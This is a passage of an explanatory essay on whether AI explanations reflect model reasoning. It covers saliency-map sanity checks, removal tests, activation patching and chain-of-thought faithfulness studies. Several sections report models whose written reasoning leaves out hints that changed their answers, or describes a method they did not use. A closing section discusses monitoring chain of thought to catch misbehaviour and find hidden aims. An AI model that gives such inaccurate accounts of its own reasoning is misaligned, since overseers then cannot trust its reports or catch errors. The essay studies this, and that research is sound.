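This is good evidence that people can use a mismatch to spot errors, though the sample contained far more errors than most users would see. If a classifier were right 90% of the time and the effects stayed the same, the average change would be 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3, or about −1.3 points. The maps could still be worthwhile, since missing an error may do much more harm than doubting a correct answer.

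The reply works only if the explanation comes from the network's own calculations, as these saliency maps did. A mismatch with radiologists' outlines can then point to something unusual about the decision. But a designer who rewarded high overlap with those outlines might teach the system to stop highlighting the metal marker, even if the network still relied on it.

The user also needs her own line of thought to compare with the explanation. A radiologist looking at an X-ray has one, but a patient probably doesn't. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) hypothesizes that people without enough intuition about a task tend to follow the model's predictions. They might not notice when the model's reason is unusual.

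A reason that seems odd to an expert may still be a good one, as grandmasters found when they learned from AlphaZero's moves. A radiologist can use her own reasoning to recognize that a saliency map is surprising, but finding out whether the network depends on the area the map marks requires testing the network.

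## Explanations that follow the network's own steps

A radiologist may recognise her own reasoning in an explanation even if the network reached its output in some other way. Many researchers therefore hold that an explanation reflects reasoning only if it reports what the network computed. Their best argument comes from cases like the metal marker, where the network relied on something that an account of the radiologist's reasoning would never mention.

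### Judging without human approval

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They offer this only as an intuitive definition, because researchers have not agreed on what a network's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes.

They argue more firmly against two ways of measuring faithfulness. The first is asking people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who understood the network well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. The second is comparing the explanation with reasons that people have marked, as the overlap score for X-rays does. Those reasons reflect what the network should do, and a good method must explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

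Jacovi and Goldberg warn that better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

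Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the network, so it loses information, and critics can expect to find inputs where it is wrong. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A saliency method could then be faithful enough for X-rays from one hospital but not for those from another. They leave the exact criteria for what counts as faithful enough to future work.

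### Scrambling the network

If an explanation describes a network, it should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. They made a saliency map for an image with a trained network.
2. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again.
3. They continued down through the network until nothing it had learned was left.
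4. They compared each new map with the original, both by eye and with several measures of similarity.

In another version, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. If its maps look like those of the properly trained network, they can't be showing what connects an image to its label. In their example, CT scans are randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stayed the same would reveal nothing about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

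The gradient method, the simplest one tested, maps how fast the score changes with each pixel. It passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient method but discards negative values as it goes back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled.

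These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", and a radiologist might find an outline of the heart and ribs just as sensible.

Two other methods had mixed results. With integrated gradients, for example, people could still see the bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were no longer correlated with those in the original map. The method multiplies the gradients by the brightness of the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

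A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results of the scrambling test depend on the images. It used tasks in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those for a random network. The failure in 2018 may therefore have been partly due to the choice of images, since a map of a photograph with one main object tends to show that object whatever the network does.

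Even a clear pass is weak evidence that the map shows what the network used. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. A map could change with every new set of weights and still highlight the lung when the network had used the marker.

### Removing the marked evidence

A more direct test is to remove the evidence that an explanation marks and see whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language systems, proposed two measures of this kind:

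comprehensiveness = score for the full input − score without the marked evidence

sufficiency = score for the full input − score for the marked evidence alone

High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the evidence. Sufficiency is confusingly named because it measures a shortfall, so a low value means that the evidence was nearly enough to produce the score by itself.

DeYoung and colleagues removed words, but the same formulas work for parts of an image. The invented X-ray has a pneumonia score of 0.82. Suppose one explanation highlights the cloudy patch in the lung and another highlights the metal marker.

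| Marked evidence | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score for it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | 0.78 | 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52 |
| Metal marker | 0.35 | 0.82 − 0.35 = 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08 |

Removing the patch barely lowers the network's score, and the patch alone doesn't produce a high score. Removing the marker cuts the score by more than half, and the marker alone produces nearly the original score. The explanation that highlights the marker therefore does better on both measures, although it shares no cells with the radiologist's outline.

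An explanation's score also depends on how much evidence it marks. One that marked the whole input would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, because keeping the whole input leaves the prediction unchanged. To control for this, when a method gives every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

### When removal misleads

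The drop of 0.47 may not be entirely due to the missing marker. To remove the marker, someone has to replace it with something, such as a grey square, and the network was never trained on X-rays with a grey square in the corner. It might give a strange score for that reason alone.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much accuracy can drop when images are altered in a way the network wasn't trained on. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a collection of photographs with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

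Their solution, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, works as follows:

1. A saliency method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. A program replaces the top share of pixels, such as 10% or 30%, with the average colour.
3. The researchers train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. They measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the method was at finding useful pixels.

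They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and deliberately ranked the useless features highest. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, it didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

On three large sets of photographs, the basic methods, including gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the results for many noisy copies of an image did much better.

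Retraining introduces a different problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that accuracy may not fall if the images contain the same information in several places. This would matter for the X-rays, because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image could each be enough to identify the hospital. If a researcher removed the marker from every X-ray, a new network could use other traces of the hospital and remain just as accurate. The test would then make the marker seem unimportant, even though the original network depended on it.

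A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For instance, if a saliency method cut each bird out along its outline, the shape of the hole might reveal the species.

Song, Cha and Seo found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026) that a map can also do better on ROAR without containing any more information about the network. Their proof uses images with two pixels, where only the left one determines the label. Suppose a map marks the left pixel for some networks and the right pixel for others. If a program changes every map to mark the left pixel, the maps no longer reveal anything about the individual networks, but they do better on ROAR because removing the left pixel always destroys the information about the label.

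Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. They compared nine kinds of map on three sets of images, with three amounts of pixel removal. One kind of blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of the 81 comparisons and another in 74, although some of the differences were small. A later variant of ROAR had the same weakness.

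The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid areas instead of scattered pixels. A retrained network was right 71% of the time when the researchers removed half of each bird photograph as random single pixels, but 28% of the time when they removed half as one random rectangle. Neither choice depended on the network, so ROAR is better evidence of where the images contain useful information than of what one particular network used.

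### The dispute over attention

Many language models calculate attention weights, which control how much information each word contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how researchers came to doubt that highlighting the words with the highest weights provides an explanation, even though the weights are part of the model.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would lead to much the same decision about the same input. If they could find some, the original weights would be hard to defend as the reason for the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this test. They trained other models to copy the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. Such comparisons can also challenge attention as an explanation, but Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to argue that some attention weights do carry useful information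 about a model's behaviour.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions about similar inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models reason in the same way if they make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse either. Two networks may reach the same prediction through different reasoning, as two doctors can with a diagnosis.

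DeYoung and colleagues compared rankings of words by attention, by gradients and by LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven of their datasets, but on five of them it agreed best with the passages that people had marked as evidence. On film reviews, for example, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.13, compared with 0.19 for LIME and 0.06 for random words. Its agreement with people was 0.42, where 1 is perfect, while LIME's was 0.28. A researcher who judged these methods by their agreement with people would often have chosen the least faithful one.

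ERASER doesn't retrain the model after removing words, so these results have the weakness that Hooker and colleagues identified. The comparison with random words helps, but it doesn't show how the model reacts to the particular gaps each method leaves.

DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention weights fall short as explanations because, by the time the model applies them, its numbers for each word already include information from other words. In "a bittersweet film", for example, a high weight on "film" might mainly pass on information about "bittersweet".

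A designer can avoid this by having one network select a passage and another choose the answer from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider such systems faithful by construction, since we know exactly what the second network read. Jacovi and Goldberg would still test these systems, because they treat any claim that a model is inherently interpretable as unproven. Their caution is reasonable, since the first network could select a passage that merely signals an answer, as the written explanations could in Camburu and colleagues' two-network design.

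### Measures that disagree

For the X-ray, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both favoured the marker, but they don't always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with a small model that has four features and an output of 20. The table gives the results for three explanations, each marking two features.

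| Marked features | Score for them alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | **13** | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | **19** |

Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. A third measure, infidelity, tests how well an explanation's importance scores predict changes in the output. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that uses these numbers as its scores has an infidelity of 0, the best possible value. Yet the two features it ranks highest, 1 and 2, are the worst pair on both other measures. Because the features interact, scores that are accurate for each feature separately can be misleading about a pair.

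This proves that the measures can conflict, but it does not show how often they do in real networks. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which different measures of saliency maps did not capture the same thing.

They argue that measurement error doesn't explain the conflict. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model but leaves open what the explanation means. If a map highlights the marker, it could mean that the pneumonia score depends on the marker, which a radiologist needs to know when deciding whether to discount the score for her patient. It could also mean that the marker alone is enough to produce the score, which an engineer needs to know to predict how the network will treat healthy patients with the same marker.

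Shanklin and colleagues use loans to illustrate the choice. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares a rejected applicant with an approved one, divides the difference in their scores among several factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly,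 the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that the method is wrong. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, and changing factors one at a time can miss causes. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one makes no difference, so neither would be counted as a cause. Jacovi and Goldberg may be right to keep human approval out of the measurement, but somebody still has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a measure.

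### Changing a step inside the network

All these removal tests alter the input and look at the output. They couldn't distinguish two networks that responded identically to every altered X-ray but used quite different intermediate steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look for the steps and change the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input.

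Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic as an example. The researchers asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A person would first think of Texas and then of Austin. To find out whether the model did something similar, they proceeded as follows:

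1. They used a replacement model, trained to imitate the original but built from parts that are easier to inspect. These parts, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
2. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The Texas feature became active before the model produced "Austin".
3. They suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California.
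4. They looked at the new answer, which was "Sacramento".

The tracing in step 2 gave the researchers only a hypothesis, which they tested with the substitution. The answer should have changed in this way only if the Texas step mattered.

Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here too, since the features belong to the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld think the substitution partly answers this objection. The new answer came from the original model, so a misleading replacement would tend to predict effects that didn't occur. They add that tracing takes too much human work per question to be practical for models that people use billions of times a day.

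The Dallas example is reassuring because the model's steps resemble a person's, but the same Anthropic study found a case where they don't. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

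This description is ideal by a literal reading of the Field Guide's fourth quality, since it gives the steps most users would take. It is also plausible, and the answer is correct, but it doesn't describe how the model did the sum. A user who relied on it to predict the model's arithmetic mistakes would look for errors in carrying, when the model could instead have estimated the size of the sum badly.

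The same approach could show whether a pneumonia network uses the hospital as an intermediate step. An engineer could look for a pattern of activations that distinguishes Mount Sinai's X-rays, replace it with the NIH's pattern and run the rest of the network. If the pneumonia score fell sharply although the image hadn't changed, she would have good evidence that the network was using the hospital.

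### Putting internal states into words

To avoid so much work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders in 2026. According to Šekrst and Geld, the system uses two adapted copies of the language model. The first turns the activations at one layer into a few phrases of English, and the second turns the English back into activations. Training rewards the first copy when the result is close to the original. The researchers measure success as

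share recovered = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction an error of 3, the share would be 0.7. The actual systems recovered about 0.6 to 0.8.

When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating those users as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In a separate test, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and applied the difference to the model. It then ended the couplet with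 "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld object that the system can reconstruct a state from a description that doesn't correctly explain what the state does. In their example, a description says that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first part to reconstruct the activations. If so, a description that gave a false purpose instead, such as estimating the reader's social class, could score just as well.

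The Anthropic researchers' own experiments give this some support. Deleting true claims from the descriptions harmed the reconstructions more than deleting false ones. But deleting a false claim also did more harm if it was related to the text the model was reading. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a claim raises the score by being close to the subject, and that true claims raise it more only because they are usually closer. Both trends were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the text. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model was doing.

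Their argument is therefore strong on what the reconstruction score can establish, but it doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them in other ways, as they did with the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available where people most want the tool, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its aims or believes it is being tested. When the Anthropic researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. But a state that only reflected how artificial a prompt looked would have produced the same result.

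Šekrst and Geld suggest splitting a description of a network's state into a part that identifies the state and a part that explains it, and labelling the explanation a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the state. For an X-ray, the first part might be "image from Mount Sinai" and the second "checking the lower lung for fluid". The description could score well because Mount Sinai's images produce distinctive activations, even if the network wasn't checking for fluid. To test the explanation, an engineer would have to alter the state and see whether the network responded as it does when the amount of fluid changes.

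## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer

Most people who want to know how a language model reached an answer read its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, rather than inspect its activations. Suppose a hospital gives such a model an X-ray and the patient's record, and the model writes: "The heart is a normal size. One lobe is cloudy. The patient has a fever. Pneumonia is therefore more likely than heart failure."

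This text appears to have all four of the Field Guide's qualities. It is easy to read, it uses the radiologist's vocabulary and answers her question about heart failure, it refers to this patient's fever, and its steps resemble her own. Many researchers accept such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this view, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 (38%) did.

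Written reasoning also has an advantage over a caption added afterwards because it can affect the answer. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and it calculates each from all the text before it, including its own. But the written steps may not affect the answer. The model could settle on pneumonia from the metal marker alone and then write the steps a doctor would expect, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when it hadn't.

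### Adding a hint

One way to investigate is to add an influence on purpose and see whether it appears in the text:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher repeats the question with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
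4. A judge, usually another language model, reads each text and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = texts that acknowledge the hint / answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 100 out of 400 answers and the written reasoning for 25 of those mentions the hint, the rate is 25%. The other 300 cases don't count, because a hint that didn't change the answer doesn't need to appear in an explanation of it.

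Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they, for example, attributed an answer to an authority figure or arranged the answers to sample questions in a pattern. These features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if a question affected the answer only through the written steps, similar steps should lead to the same answer. In these experiments, the answers differed even though the steps gave no sign of the added feature.

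Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not necessarily more complete.

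Young then tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

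These results are more encouraging than Anthropic's, but DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. The studies used different prompts, versions of the model and judges, and Young went on to measure how much the choice of judge matters.

### How the judge affects the rate

Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three judges to the same 10,276 texts, covering five of the six kinds of hint. The first was a program that searched for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same program but sent any text without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The overall rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (Young's results for the separate kinds of hint imply about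 82% for the first judge, so the 74.4% is less certain than the other two.)

The gap between the second and third judges depended heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Details of the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% |

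For the expert's opinion, the panel found an acknowledgement in 883 texts where Sonnet found none, while Sonnet found one in only two texts where the panel did not. A text could mention the professor in passing and then argue for B on other grounds. A judge that requires only a mention would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge that requires the text to present the professor's opinion as a reason would not.

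The two judges agreed on 56.5% of these texts. That sounds like more than it is, because two judges who approved 97.3% and 53.9% of the texts at random would agree on

0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537

or 53.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the remaining possible agreement that the judges achieved. Here it is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect.

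The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth with the panel as judge, but they ranked seventh and third with Sonnet. Young doesn't claim that any judge is correct, and recommends reporting a range. A hospital that chose between two models using rates from different papers might therefore be comparing the judges rather than the models.

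### Thinking text and final answer

Reasoning models write a long thinking text, in which they work on the problem, and then a shorter final answer for the user. Someone who sees only the final answer may miss an acknowledgement of the hint in the thinking text. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted option. Such words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

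Models differed widely in where they mentioned the hint. It appeared only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, although some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers may have been cut off. GPT-OSS-120B used no hint-related words in its 819 final answers. Where the hint appeared also depended on its kind. When models followed the professor, they mentioned the professor in both texts in 58.8% of cases, but they usually referred to an earlier answer only in the thinking text.

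Searching for words is a crude method. Listed words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" could easily appear in a science question for other reasons, and a long text has more chances to contain them. The search also misses paraphrases, as Young notes. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but a gap this large is good reason to test the text that users will see. A high rate for the thinking text doesn't help the radiologist if the hospital's software hides that text.

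### Altering the written steps

In the other main test, researchers change the chain of thought but keep the question the same. They might replace "The heart is a normal size" with "The heart is enlarged" and let the model finish. If it still answers "pneumonia", that sentence probably had little effect on the diagnosis.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning of Claude models. Young reports that they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied substantially from task to task. This variation makes it hard to say in general whether chain of thought is faithful. A model might need its written steps for a long sum but not for a question whose answer it can recall at once.

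An unchanged answer can also be hard to interpret, because the model might have used the text but corrected the inserted mistake without writing the correction. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because damaged text may disrupt the model the way a grey square can disrupt an image classifier.

Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that every extra word lets a model do more computation before it answers, whatever the word means. On some tasks, researchers have replaced the intermediate text with meaningless filler and kept much of its benefit. So if deleting the steps lowers accuracy, the cause may be the loss of either their content or the extra computation.

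Wang argues that reasoning usually takes place in a model's internal states and that the text shows only part of it. One piece of evidence is that, in reasoning models, the internal states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the answer appears in the text. Wang grants that many of the relevant studies don't control for the amount of calculation, and treats the conclusion as a default assumption with exceptions. The main exception is a system that has to use its written steps, for example because a separate program calculates the answer from them.

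Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at the links between steps. They work out which earlier steps are enough to justify each new one, and then measure how much the model's predictions depend on those steps and how much on the rest of the text:

unfaithful share = dependence on other steps / total dependence on earlier steps

If 0.9 units of the information behind a diagnosis come from sentences that support it and 0.3 from sentences that don't, the share from unsupportive sentences is 0.3/1.2, or 25%. On mathematical problems and questions that require several facts, a higher share for the final answer went with greater uncertainty about that answer. The share had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so a reader can't assume a correct answer came from the steps above it. The measure also takes the question as given, so it would not detect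 a hint, or a metal marker, that affected the answer directly.

### Leaving out an influence

Defenders of chain of thought object that the hint test is too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish unfaithful text from incomplete text. A model does many calculations in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe them all. A text that doesn't mention the professor may still accurately describe the other influences on the answer.

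They repeated the hint test on three fairly small models from the Llama and Gemma families. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts did not mention it. In these cases, they then replaced the whole text with three dots. With the professor hint, this changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, which suggests that those answers had depended on the text. For the other two models, the figure was usually below 20%.

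In another test, researchers adjusted a model's weights to make it forget one written reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning texts they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This standard is lenient because one such step was enough for the whole text to pass.

Zaman and Srivastava also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written steps. They found that the steps can carry some of the effect without mentioning the hint. In the X-ray case, the marker might lead the model to write that one lobe is cloudy, and that sentence might then lead to the diagnosis. The sentence would be a real step towards the answer rather than an invention after the fact, but the radiologist would still not learn about the marker.

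As part of their case for incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 texts for each question and asked how often at least one of several would mention the hint. With 16 texts and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for the Gemma model and below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra texts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rate that rises with the number of texts as a sign that the texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

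This inference is weak. If each text independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

The rate would rise from 10% to 81% whatever the reason for the omissions. The experiment shows that the models can mention the professor, but a radiologist normally reads only one text, so the relevant rate for her is still 10%.

### Predicting answers to related questions

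Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the hint test works only while hints can mislead a model, which happens less often as models improve. They instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. Hong and Roth ran a similar test with people as observers, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues used five other language models.

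The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, including records of heart disease, diabetes and income, and a set of moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the two questions described real cases that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. An observer saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the model's next answer with and without its explanation of the first. The main measure is

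share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, this is (0.814 − 0.740) / (1 − 0.740), or about 28%. The last column of the table shows how often all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible gain | All observers wrong |
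|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for every model, with shares from 11.0 to 36.5%, which is solid evidence that they contain information about how models decide. But these are averages, and the share varied widely by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

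A plausible explanation might help an observer even if it had nothing to do with the model's own reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the shares were 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

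This supports the claim that models have some special access to their own reasoning, but the advantage is small, since the substitutes gave 88 to 95% of the benefit. Some of the substitutes may have been accurate, because two models can weigh a patient's symptoms in the same way. Even so, the main result alone is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it first appears.

Most of the results also concern explanations that the models wrote for users, not their chains of thought. The researchers compared the two for the Qwen 3 family and found the chains of thought less useful to observers, perhaps because they were more than five times as long. The two observers that predicted best without an explanation gained only about five points from one, while the other three gained 11 or 12. A radiologist who already knows how the model tends to answer might gain even less.

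### Monitoring a model through its text

Developers also read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. The research organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the text needn't record every influence on the model to be useful for this. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that a model uses to plan and remember intermediate results. On this view, developers should ask whether the text contains enough information to monitor the model in practice, and METR's experiments suggested that it might.

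The argument is strongest for behaviour too complicated for a model to carry out without writing things down. It doesn't apply to a diagnosis that a model can reach from a corner marker without written reasoning. Developers also can't assume that what they found for one model holds for the next. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

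### Which result would settle the dispute

Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer depends on what the reader wants to use it for. A radiologist deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs to know about influences that should make her doubt it. A hint test could settle whether the reasoning is adequate for her if it used cues she might meet in practice, such as another hospital's marker or an earlier report with the wrong diagnosis. The reasoning would have to acknowledge the cue in nearly every case where the cue changed the answer, and radiologists would have to agree with the judge about what counts as an acknowledgement. If the reasoning acknowledged the cue in only 75% of those cases, she would get no warning about one in four of the changed diagnoses. For her purpose, it makes no difference whether reasoning that omits the cue is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

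If she wants to correct the model by editing a step, she needs evidence that its answers follow its steps. Wang describes an experiment that would provide it, in which researchers change the meaning of one relevant step but keep the amount of calculation the same. The answer should change accordingly, and an equally long text without that content shouldn't have the same effect. If changing "normal size" to "enlarged" reliably moved the diagnosis towards heart failure, she could correct the model this way even if it sometimes failed a hint test.

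An engineer who wants to know how the model will treat other patients needs a test like the one by Mayne and colleagues, using the hospital's own cases and people as the observers. The model's explanations should improve the observers' predictions clearly more than another model's explanations do. A developer who monitors the model's written reasoning needs cases where the model is known to have misbehaved, and has to count how many a reader of the reasoning would catch. The developer would have to repeat that count for each new model.

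## Whether the four qualities conflict and what they leave out

A language model's written diagnosis can seem to have all four of the Field Guide's qualities and still fail to mention the metal marker that led to it. This may be because the qualities conflict with accuracy or with each other, so that no single explanation can give readers everything they need. It may also be because the list of qualities is incomplete.

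### Short or complete

Every readable explanation leaves something out, but how much this matters depends on the network. In the invented X-ray case, removing the marker lowered the pneumonia score from 0.82 to 0.35, so one sentence about the marker accounts for more than half of the score. If a different network reached 0.80 by adding 0.02 for each of 40 small features, a list of five features, however well written, would account for only 0.10, or an eighth of the score.

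For that second network, the conflict is unavoidable if the radiologist wants to know everything that contributed to the score. It may disappear if she asks a narrower question. If 35 of the 40 features add as much to the heart failure score as to the pneumonia score, and nothing else affects the heart failure score, the other five are a complete answer to "why pneumonia rather than heart failure?"

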